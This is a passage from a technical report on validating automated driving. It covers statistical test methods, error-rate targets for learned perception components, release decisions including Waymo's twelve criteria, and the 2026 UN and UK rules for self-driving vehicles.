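| Sequential testing | + | 0 | + | + |
| Bayesian statistics | + | − to + | − to + | + |
| Routes chosen to provoke failures | − to + | − | − | 0 to + |
| Extreme value analysis | + | − to + | 0 | − to + |
| Replaying old recordings | + | 0 | − | − |
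| Scenario-based testing | 0 to + | 0 | 0 | − to + |

Betschinske and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective. For completeness, they include accepting less certainty, but they do not count it as a genuine approach because it shortens the test by weakening it.

Working back from harm to behaviour gets the best overall ratings. It changes the limit but leaves the way of testing it the same. Redundancy has no major gaps in its method, but the tester needs full knowledge of the system, and a developer can rarely afford a second, fully independent channel for a complex function such as emergency braking. In practice, redundancy mostly reduces the testing of subfunctions.

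No approach is both widely accepted and fully formalised, and the literature largely lacks detailed examples of their use. Betschinske and colleagues consider research on trigger-and-response splits and extreme value analysis particularly important, because engineers also learn how the system works by examining the events that precede a failure. They also suggest combining approaches, for instance by replaying recordings from demanding routes and counting false collision predictions. However, each approach has its own assumptions, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate the result.

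They conclude that none of the alternatives can fully replace road testing. The methods need road data, for example to find out how often a trigger occurs or to record near-collisions. It is not settled how much road testing should remain. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving, suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much as current Level 2 systems. The limits for Level 3 are far stricter, so counting events over that amount of driving would not be enough on its own to show that a system meets them. The developer would have to justify the difference with methods from this table.

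## Setting error-rate targets for learned components

A team that trains an object detector works with recorded images, so no vehicle brakes in response to the detector's output. The team therefore cannot test the detector against a limit of one unjustified braking per 100,000 km and needs a target for the detector's own errors.

That target depends above all on whether errors in consecutive images are independent. Suppose a camera takes 10 frames per second, and the car brakes only if an obstacle appears in its path in five consecutive frames. At a mean speed of 50 km/h, the car covers 100,000 km in 2,000 hours and processes 72 million frames. If phantom obstacles appear in each frame independently, the detector can report one in up to 2.7% of frames, because five in a row will then occur only about once in 100,000 km. If every phantom lasts at least half a second, as the shadow of a bridge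 might, each one makes the car brake, so the detector can report only one phantom in all 72 million frames.

### Which errors matter

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sorts perception errors by their effect on the car's decisions. Some errors make a situation look more dangerous than it is, such as a phantom obstacle or an underestimated distance. Others make it look safer, such as a missed car. Either kind matters only if it changes what the planning software does. Missing a car in the next lane usually changes nothing, but missing one ahead matters once it is closer than the safe following distance.

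With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 21 m to stop from 50 km/h and 111 m from 130 km/h. A detector that first finds a stationary car at 80 m therefore leaves enough room to stop in city traffic but not on the motorway.

The duration of a false alarm also affects its risk. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h leads to a severe injury only if the following car is less than 20 m behind. They therefore leave false alarms out of their motorway example, but a developer whose criterion limits unjustified braking itself would have to include them.

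For the remaining errors, they use a simple product:

collision rate = rate of relevant errors × probability of a dangerous traffic situation

A missed detection is dangerous if the car ahead is braking or the two cars are less than five seconds from a collision. In drone recordings of German motorways, at least one of these conditions held 31% of the time at 80 to 100 km/h and 12% of the time above 130 km/h. The average, weighted by how often people drive at each speed, is 19.9%. If the car may have one collision with severe or fatal injuries per million hours, about an eighth of the human rate in this example, the detector may have one relevant miss per 200,000 hours.

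Multiplying the rates of misses and dangerous situations is valid only if the two are independent. Spray behind a lorry breaks this assumption because it hides the lorry from the sensors just when the car is following it. Oboril and colleagues also acknowledge that figures from human drivers may not apply to an automated car.

### From single errors to hazardous patterns

One missed frame rarely causes a crash, because later stages of the software correct it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, from the University of Waterloo and the supplier Denso, therefore derive the target from the pattern of errors that would cause a crash:

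crash rate = rate of the scenario × P(hazardous pattern | scenario) × P(crash | hazardous pattern)

In one worked example, a car with a laser-scanner detector running at 10 frames per second approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. A tracker links the detections over time and drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. Physical analysis and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, makes a crash unavoidable. For a crash to occur, the detector must therefore miss the stopped vehicle at least 14 times during an approach of up to 55 frames.

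Salay and colleagues then tested the detector on frames with a car ahead:

| Scene | Frames tested | Missed | Upper bound for misses | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but with only 67 frames the upper bound is high. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute 89% of the calculated risk, so recording more of them would lower the bound faster than improving the detector. The combined probability is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. With one approach every 500 m, and assuming that every such pattern ends in a crash, the bound is one crash per 5,000 km. No developer could release a car with a bound that high, but the calculation links a quantity testers can measure to a crash rate.

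The last column assumes misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars, but a detector that misses an unusual car will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 in every frame, perhaps because of its shape. The share of missed frames in ordinary scenes then rises only from 6.7% to 6.8%, but the chance of a hazardous pattern rises nearly 90-fold, to 1.0 × 10⁻³ per approach.

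Average accuracy on a benchmark cannot show this difference. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in recall looks like noise. Mean average precision, the usual score for comparing detectors, also averages over object classes and confidence thresholds, although the car drives with only one threshold setting. Both scores treat a missed car parked across the street the same as a missed car in front of the bumper. Salay and colleagues cite an earlier template for safety arguments that contains two sample claims without connecting them: that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images.

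The proposed alternative is a separate score for each hazard and condition, such as the share of crowded-scene frames in which the detector misses the car directly ahead. A developer who replaces the detector needs to measure only these scores again.

### Frames, objects and sequences

At 10 frames per second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so one that is right in 99.9% of them is wrong in 36. If the 36 errors are spread over the hour, the tracker bridges each one and the passengers notice nothing. If they come in a row, the car goes 3.6 seconds without a correct detection and travels 50 m at 50 km/h.

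Oboril and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a research detector on 1.4 hours of real recordings and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They count every frame as a new situation, which gives 12.1 errors per hour and, with the traffic probabilities above, a severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would give a severe collision every 2.3 hours. They concede that their method scores one miss of 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames each, and plan to include duration in later work. Neither result describes a commercial car, because the researchers used a single laser scanner and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

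A target per object avoids this ambiguity, because it limits the share of objects that the detector fails to find in time. Vaicenavicius and colleagues relate the number of chances to the length r of road on which a detection is still useful, the frame rate f and the speed v:

number of chances = r × f / v

A car driving at 50 km/h and processing 10 frames per second has 14 chances to recognize an object over a 20 m stretch. At 100 km/h it has seven, so a per-object error-rate target set for one speed does not carry over to another.

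Even objects can be too small a unit for statistics, because ten parked cars in one street share the same light, the same rain on the sensor and often the same angle of view. The safest unit is the sequence, a continuous recording made at one place and time. For 95% confidence, a developer needs about three divided by the permitted error probability in independent error-free units, as with the event-free distance on the road. For a permitted probability of 1 in 1,000, that is 2,995 units. A camera records that many frames in five minutes, but five error-free minutes in one street show little about any other street. If each sequence lasts 20 seconds, 2,995 of them amount to only 17 hours of recording, but collecting them at nearly 3,000 different places and times is expensive.

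### Does a target met in dry weather hold in rain?

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) tested whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another. The result depended almost entirely on the choice of unit. ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" for parts of a system but doesn't define it, and the statistical example in its annex assumes a single environment.

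Patel and Jung's detector uses four neural networks to find cars in laser-scanner data. A detection is more uncertain if the networks' estimates of the car's position differ, or if they give a low probability that the car exists. The system discards detections above a chosen uncertainty threshold before they reach the planning software. The target limits the share of wrong detections among the rest, averaged over frames, to 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. Patel and Jung also tried looser limits of 5% and 10% to see where the data would give a clear result.

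The test has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold on data from one condition, such as clear weather, with a method that guarantees the limit with 95% confidence for data of the same kind.
2. Apply the same threshold, unchanged, to data from another condition, such as rain.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.

The target applies in the new condition if the whole interval is within the limit, and does not apply if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is "not determined", so a lack of data does not count as success.

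Patel and Jung tested transfers between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. They reached a decision in 168 of 240 cases when they counted frames as independent units, but in only five cases when they counted sequences. All five were at the 10% limit, and the target was applicable in each.

The nuScenes validation data explain the difference. They contain 6,019 annotated frames, spaced half a second apart, but only 150 sequences. At a limit of 1%, a developer needs 299 error-free units to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. There are enough frames for this but far too few sequences, and only 24 of the sequences show rain in daylight. For a limit of 0.1%, there would be too few frames as well.

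The truth lies somewhere between the two counts. A standard approximation for n frames, with m frames per sequence and a correlation ρ between errors in the same sequence, is:

equivalent independent frames ≈ n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 40 frames per sequence, the 6,019 frames are equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1 and about 290 at 0.5. Patel and Jung leave estimating this correlation to future work and recommend counting sequences until then.

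The frame-level results are still useful as warnings. In one transfer at the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. Yet the area under the ROC curve, a common benchmark measure of how well the uncertainty score separates wrong detections from correct ones, improved slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. The share rose because the detector made more wrong detections in rain and they were spread differently over the frames. Rain may not be the cause, because the rain recordings also come from different places with different traffic.

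Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. A frame in which the system accepts no detections counts as error-free, so a detector that never reports a car meets the target. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planning software. On nuScenes, the detector found only 40% of the annotated cars before it discarded anything. If it then kept 29% of its correct detections, the planner would receive about 12% of the cars.

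If a target turns out not to apply in rain, the supplier can choose a separate threshold for rain, but the car must then detect rain reliably. The manufacturer can also remove rain from the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere in the system. If the result is "not determined", the condition remains unverified and the developer has to record more sequences.

### Using test data more than once

A test set loses its value once developers learn from it. Suppose a detector fails on one sequence in 500. On a test set of 2,995 sequences, it will fail about six times. The developers study these six sequences and retrain the network until it handles them. The next run has no failures and seems to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but if the retraining helped only with those six sequences, the rate in traffic is still about 1 in 500. On a fresh test set of the same size, the detector would have a 0.25%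 chance of passing without a failure.

This is why Werling and colleagues want to keep validation data away from developers: even indirect knowledge of the test can influence design choices.

If the developers learn only whether the network passed, they can divide the significance level among several planned attempts, as in a road test. For ten attempts at an overall 5%, each attempt is tested at 0.5%, which raises the required number of error-free sequences from 2,995 to 5,296. Reusing one test set in this way takes much less data than collecting ten separate sets, but a single detailed error report to the training team invalidates the method.

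Leakage can also happen by accident if a developer divides frames at random between training and testing, because almost every test frame then closely resembles one in the training data. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, lists this as a lack of independence. Patel and Jung checked its effect by testing thresholds in the same condition in which they had chosen them. They found the limit exceeded in none of 112 checks when they divided the nuScenes data by frame, and in five of 113 when they divided it by sequence. Both results are within the 7.5% that the method permits, but Patel and Jung regard the result from dividing by frame as weak evidence because the two halves of the data were so similar.

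### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO published the specification in 2024 to supplement ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2026) summarises its main demands. Developers must derive the AI system's safety requirements from the requirements the vehicle's designers assigned to it, the range of inputs it will meet, and an analysis of how it can fail. They must link every safety requirement to requirements for the data so that an assessor can trace either to the other. They must test the AI system on its own and again as part of the larger system, and monitor it after release. A modified system needs new approval. According to Patel and Jung, developers must also report if the AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its input range.

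Werling and colleagues at BMW build on the specification but object to its assumption that someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates and assigned them to the AI component under the two older standards. They argue that this has not happened for Level 3 systems. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it. BMW does it with a simulation that links detection distances to injuries. The calculation by Salay and colleagues shows that a derivation is possible for one scenario, but it leaves the risk from all other scenarios as an unknown term.

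Without a derivation, two error-rate targets for the same component can differ greatly, as an example by Abbaspour and colleagues shows. A learned component decides at least five times a second whether the car is inside its ODD. The sample requirement is at least 99% correct decisions and no more than one false decision in ten hours. At five decisions a second, ten hours contain 180,000 decisions, so the 99% target allows 1,800 errors, while the hourly target allows one.

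The paper also mentions a vehicle-level limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false decision in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so meeting the limit requires that no more than one false decision in 1,000 lead to an undesired event. The example, which the paper describes as a proof of concept, does not estimate this fraction. Instead, the developer compares the measured risk with the limit during validation and tightens the requirements until the system passes, for example by raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.85. This works only if the developer can measure the vehicle-level rate directly, and the main reason to set component targets is to avoid that measurement.

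### Driver assistance below the integrity levels

Abbaspour and colleagues mainly discuss components that developers often exempt from this kind of analysis. ISO 26262 labels hazards below its integrity levels A to D as QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality processes are enough.

Abbaspour and colleagues consider a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, and a learned component wrongly locates it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. They rate severity, exposure and controllability all at 2, which results in QM. Under ISO 21448, however, the developer must assess the residual risk whatever the exposure, because severity and controllability are both above zero, and may still need an error-rate target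 for the component.

This reading of the two standards is sound, and BMW's engineers reach the same conclusion from practice. In a lane-keeping example by Werling and colleagues, a simple limit on steering force handles violent errors, which have the highest integrity level. Gentle drifting out of the lane usually rates QM because the driver can correct it, but they still limit it to the one failure per 1,000 hours mentioned earlier.

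Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk in the hands-off case exceeds the acceptance criterion, so the case does not show how large that risk is. Still, a low exposure rating can mislead, particularly for learned functions. Few drivers use a road beside a motorway on any given day, but a commuter who lives on such a road uses it every morning, and the component may make the same mistake each time.

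### Models without an object list

Some newer driving systems have no separate detector. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a planned path. A vision-language-action model also outputs a written explanation, for example that the car is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. If the model doesn't output a list of objects, evaluators can't count missed pedestrians, so an error-rate target can apply only to the path.

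The developer then loses most of the savings from testing components separately, because supporting a limit like BMW's one failure in two million encounters would again require about two million successful encounters with the complete system. The uncertainty thresholds that Patel and Jung studied are not readily available either. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) points out that these models do not provide calibrated uncertainty estimates, and that a company that buys one from a supplier may be unable to retrain it to do so.

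Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA tested the company's Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. They disturbed the images in 1,996 recorded clips in eight ways: darkening, brightening, two densities of fog and four levels of random noise. This gave 15,968 disturbed runs.

The disturbance changed the model's written explanation in 34% of the runs, and in those runs the planned path moved about five times as far on average as in the others. The amount of wording that changed was almost unrelated to how far the path moved, so a single changed word could accompany as large an error as a complete rewrite. A change in the explanation is therefore a useful warning, but the explanation is a poor substitute for an object list.

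They report two values for each driving task. The noise threshold is the highest tested noise level at which the planned path's average error stays within 15% of its value on clean images. Among runs with a changed explanation, the severity rate is the share in which the path moved far enough to fall into the top two of six bands. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, gives these severe cases as a share of all disturbed runs.

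| Driving task | Clips | Noise threshold | Severity rate | Severe share of all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Responding to a stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The model tolerates more noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, but its errors there are more often severe. A traffic light stays visible through heavy noise, but if the model misreads it, the car drives on instead of stopping. A single noise limit for all driving would hide this difference. However, the evidence for the higher thresholds is uneven. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj resampled the clips, stop signals reached the threshold of 70 in only 56% of the samples.

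They propose the two values together as an acceptance criterion for residual risk under ISO 21448. A planner would pass a scenario if the noise stays below the threshold and the severity rate below a chosen maximum. This is useful for describing where a model is robust, but it does not limit residual risk.

The threshold is set only relative to the model's own error on clean images. At stop signals, that error already averages 2.47 m, nearly twice the error in lane keeping, so the 15% allowance permits a larger increase there. The average can also stay within the allowance when a few runs have very large errors. Severity is the distance between two planned paths, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj did not check whether either path would have led to a collision. They acknowledge this, describe the 15% allowance as arbitrary, and leave open how to derive the maximum severity rate from a level of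 risk that society accepts.

The two values also do not measure how often such disturbances occur in traffic. Suppose that a car meets one stop signal per kilometre and that, at one signal in 10,000, the camera image is as badly disturbed as in the tests. With a severe-error share of 2.9%, the model would plan a severely wrong path once every 340,000 km. A developer would still need to know what share of those paths end in a collision. The sample is also far too small to support a strict limit. Even zero severe errors in the 302 clips with stop signals would support a limit of only about one in 100.

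A developer can avoid some of these problems by setting the target for another part of the car. In BMW's architecture, for example, an end-to-end network could serve as the channel that handles normal driving. The error-rate targets would then apply to the three sensor channels that can override it, which do track individual objects. Those targets would have to be stricter if the network drove into more dangerous situations.

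## Using the estimate in the release decision

Road tests, simulations and component tests all produce an estimated event rate with a margin of error. To decide on release, the developer compares the upper confidence bound of that rate with the limit. Using the best estimate instead would be too lenient, because a car whose true rate is exactly at the limit of one unjustified braking per 100,000 km has a 42% chance of completing 300,000 km with two events or fewer, which would put its estimated rate below the limit.

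The 95% upper bound is the event rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. For a test of fixed distance d, it is 3.0 / d after no events, 4.7 / d after one and 6.3 / d after two. If part of the estimate comes from simulation, the bound must also allow for the simulator's bias. The following table applies the rule to three cars with invented results and a limit of 10⁻⁵ per km.

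| Car | Road test | Best estimate per km | 95% upper bound | Track test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 event in 600,000 km | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | No problems | Release |
| B | 2 events in 400,000 km | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | No problems | Not yet |
| C | 1 event in 600,000 km | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Hits a dummy in a wheelchair in 6 of 40 runs | No release |

Car B's estimated rate is half the limit, but the test was too short to rule out a rate above the limit. The test has not shown that the car is too dangerous either, because the 95% lower bound, 9 × 10⁻⁷, is below the limit. Car C has the same road record as car A, and no amount of further driving without unjustified braking would make car C fit for release.

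### The second condition in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sets two conditions for showing that a function is safe enough. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users" (as quoted by Putze and colleagues). Car C meets its limit for unjustified braking but violates the second condition.

A driving function could meet a limit on collisions with pedestrians even if it often fails to brake for wheelchair users. Suppose the car has to brake for a wheelchair user once per 20 million km and hits the person in 15% of those encounters. That is one collision per 133 million km. If the limit for all collisions with pedestrians is one per 50 million km, collisions with wheelchair users account for only 38% of it, although the car hits about one in seven of the wheelchair users it has to brake for.

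The standard does not define "unreasonable" numerically in this condition. A developer can set a limit per encounter or ask whether a careful driver would have stopped in the same situation.

Showing that a scenario is dangerous takes far less testing than showing that it is safe. Six collisions in 40 runs are enough for 95% confidence that the car fails in at least 6.7% of such encounters. The developer would need 2,995 runs without a collision to show, with the same confidence, that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000. The condition also covers only known scenarios, so a developer who never tests with a wheelchair cannot violate it in this way. An assessor should therefore check which road users the developer included in the tests, as well as the results.

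### After a failed test

The developer of car B can fix the car, restrict its ODD or test it again. Suppose both unjustified brakings happened under bridges in low sun, and the developer retrains the network, replays the two recordings and finds that the new software no longer brakes. The new version still needs its own test. Striking out the two events and keeping the 400,000 km would lower the upper bound to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ and pass the car, but the old software drove those kilometres.

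A developer may also be tempted to remove events from the record by restricting the ODD. Excluding low sun would leave no events in the remaining kilometres, but two or three events will often have something in common by chance. Suppose that a car whose event rate is exactly at the limit drives 400,000 km, divided equally among ten conditions that do not affect that rate. The chance of no events is 1.8%. If the developer may exclude any one condition after seeing the results, the chance of no events in the remaining kilometres rises to 11%, more than twice the permitted 5%. The developer therefore needs an engineering reason why low sun causes the braking, or a fresh test in the restricted ODD. The car must also recognise low sun reliably enough to stop using the function in time.

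Testing again without changes makes sense if the developer believes that car B was unlucky, but the new test should be long enough to allow several events.

For car C, the developer has to fix the detection of wheelchair users or keep the car off roads where it could meet them. The second option rules out city driving. It may allow motorway driving, although a wheelchair user could still be on the road after a breakdown.

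### Waymo's twelve criteria

Release decisions involve more than one rate. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the robotaxi company Waymo reviews before a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies them to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. The criteria build on methods from *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) and on the approach to safety cases in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023).

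| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Event rate? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have analysed all hazards in scope and reduced those above a risk target | No |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | No |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks for each requirement, and the risk from those it fails | No |
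| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Scores against a model driver in conflicts that other road users start | No |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Yes |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, compared with target rates | Yes |
| 7. Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, and rates of compliance with the most important rules | Partly |
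| 8. Vulnerable road users | A qualitative review of notable events, with collision rates and scores from other criteria | Partly |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios that could injure people badly, how often new ones turn up, and how the car performs | No |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every bug in scope, judged by its worst plausible result | No |
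| 11. Risk management | Likelihood and severity of remaining risks, on a scale calibrated to collision rates | Indirectly |
| 12. Field safety | Monitoring of new risks in service and the response to them | No |

Only criteria 5 and 6 are mainly event rates. The predicted collision rate combines collisions and near-collisions from testing and earlier operation with simulations of how those events might have turned out. Waymo includes data from earlier releases that it considers still relevant, which is reasonable only if the new version behaves like them. For criterion 4, Waymo compares the car with a reference model that sets a stricter standard than the average driver, such as NIEON, which simulates an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict.

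BMW's framework adds up the injury rates from all identified scenarios. Favarò and colleagues consider a complete sum unachievable at present for a system with so many different sources of harm, so Waymo combines the results for its twelve criteria by judgement, and no criterion formally outranks the others. A single event can still block a release or restrict a service, and both have happened.

At Waymo, each method has an owner, who reports on the new release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each evaluation begins so that staff can't loosen them once they know the result. Fixing the test distance in advance similarly prevents a developer from stopping when the results happen to look good.

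The board decides both whether and how to release the software. It can leave out a new capability such as driving in denser fog, introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's total distance, or allow less driving in a city where the company is less certain of the conditions. If the upper bound for injuries is one per 10 million km, a cap of 2 million km keeps the expected number of injuries to at most 0.2. But a cap does not make the car safer for the people who encounter it, so it cannot make an unacceptable injury rate acceptable.

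The guidelines contain no numerical targets, so an outsider can see which questions Waymo asks but not how good the results have to be. For example, the published criteria do not determine whether Waymo should release a version with 10% more predicted minor collisions than the last one and half as many strandings on fast roads. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after they have agreed on what to measure.

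### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). There are two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries, such as Japan and the members of the EU, whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can turn into national law.

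The regulation is not yet in force. The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives a shorter estimate of about a month.

Both texts require the manufacturer to run a safety management system from development to the end of the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service. It presents the results in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.

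The claim could be, for example, that unjustified braking injures no more people than the manufacturer's criterion allows. The argument would derive the event limit from the injury limit, and the evidence would include accident data, estimates of how often braking leads to injury, and the test log. An approval authority or assessor can then challenge any of these steps. An event limit can therefore be central to an approval, even if the manufacturer chose it.

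The UN rules do not appear to set a numerical limit on residual risk. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley found general requirements in the draft technical regulation, such as that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance requirements. The final changes to the UN Regulation concerned numbering, fallback behaviour and data recording, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a summary on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. The EU's own approval rules do include the indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

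A guidance document will explain how to apply the rules, but it cannot add obligations to them. The May 2026 draft contains thresholds, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes them as definitions of the critical occurrences that manufacturers must report after deployment. A vote on the guidance could take place in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

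### A competent and careful driver

The rules require the ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", rather than to meet a numerical target. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed addition to the guidance that would let manufacturers apply this standard in several ways but require them to explain their choice. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver, show that it behaves as a careful driver would, or combine the two. The proposal does not presume that any approach is better than the others.

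Whether a car passes can depend on whether it is judged by how it drives or by how often it crashes. Suppose a car keeps its distance, signals correctly and obeys every traffic rule, but brakes without cause once per 20,000 km on average. An examiner who rides along for 200 km has a 99% chance of never seeing this happen and would probably rate the driving as careful. The same car might fail a comparison of its rear-end collision rate with that of careful human drivers.

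The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the United States, supported the technical regulation but objected that this standard has no objective measure. The draft specified neither the human baseline nor how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. It also had no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so manufacturers could face open-ended testing. The Alliance called the ban on causing collisions unachievable, given obscured sensors, stopping distances and the unpredictable behaviour of others, and preferred a standard of unreasonable risk. The lack of an objective measure is also a practical difficulty under American law, because federal vehicle standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own cars.

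These criticisms are fair if the text is read as a test, because no finite amount of driving can show that a car will never cause a collision. But the numbers are missing deliberately, since a safety case is meant to let the manufacturer propose a measure and the authority judge it.

### Why the rules rely less on pass marks

When the drafts came before the UN forum in March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, explained that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The same rules have to cover a motorway function, a robotaxi and a driverless lorry, so a fixed test would suit only some of them.

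Britain's Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) gives the fullest reasons for avoiding a numerical target. The consultation document proposes ten safety principles for authorising self-driving vehicles, with the same standard of careful and competent driving. The department decided against suggested targets such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early deployments will be too small for statistically significant results. Crash rates also differ between types of road, local data are often thin, and police records omit some collisions. In addition, nobody knows when a vehicle is authorised whether it meets a collision target.

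The department proposes to judge behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition of a careful and competent driver: one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The argument about insufficient data is convincing for deaths and serious injuries but much weaker for hazardous behaviours, since ten cars can test a limit of one unjustified braking per 100,000 km in 75 days. Behavioural assessment also depends on the department's assumption that the fleet will make the roads safer if individual vehicles behave like careful drivers. The department can check this only with rates. It will have to compare the fleet's record with this assumption every year, so after authorisation it will need the numbers it leaves out of the authorisation itself.

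### What an average rate can hide

A low average does not show who is at risk, how the car drives when nothing goes wrong, or whether the same fault keeps injuring people. Suppose a robotaxi company has to choose between versions A and B of its software. Version B brakes earlier for uncertain detections near the kerb, which protects pedestrians but leads to more rear-end collisions. The table gives invented predictions of people injured per 100 million km.

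| | Human drivers | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 30 | 48 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 62 |

Version A has the lower total, but it would injure 30% more pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. Under the sixth of the British principles, a self-driving vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which would count heavily against version A. Waymo's real fleet, the best known, does not show such an increase. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's figures of 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than with human drivers, and 82% fewer for cyclists.

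But the example also supports using rates. Without the figures, nobody would know that version A shifts risk to pedestrians. A panel that relied only on the principle of taking particular care around vulnerable people would choose version B, perhaps without realising that 12 fewer pedestrians and cyclists but 18 more people in vehicles would be injured. There are reasons to accept this exchange, for instance that pedestrians did not choose to ride in a robotaxi, and a company that has the figures has to state those reasons.

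Injury rates are less helpful for judging reckless driving that happens to injure nobody. Suppose version B drives through a red light once per 50,000 km when it detects no cross traffic, and one in 1,000 of these violations injures someone. A test of a million kilometres would include about 20 violations, with a 98% chance that none of them injured anyone. Over 100 million km, the violations would cause about two injuries, too few to affect the choice between the versions. Yet a human who drove this way would be driving dangerously, even if the junction was empty.

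The problem shows up if the company counts red-light violations instead of injuries, as Waymo's seventh criterion allows, but the company then needs a limit on the violation rate. If it used the rate at which human drivers run red lights, that limit would allow it to release a car that it knows will break the law in a particular way. Accident statistics cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because the answer depends on what society expects of a company that could have corrected the software.

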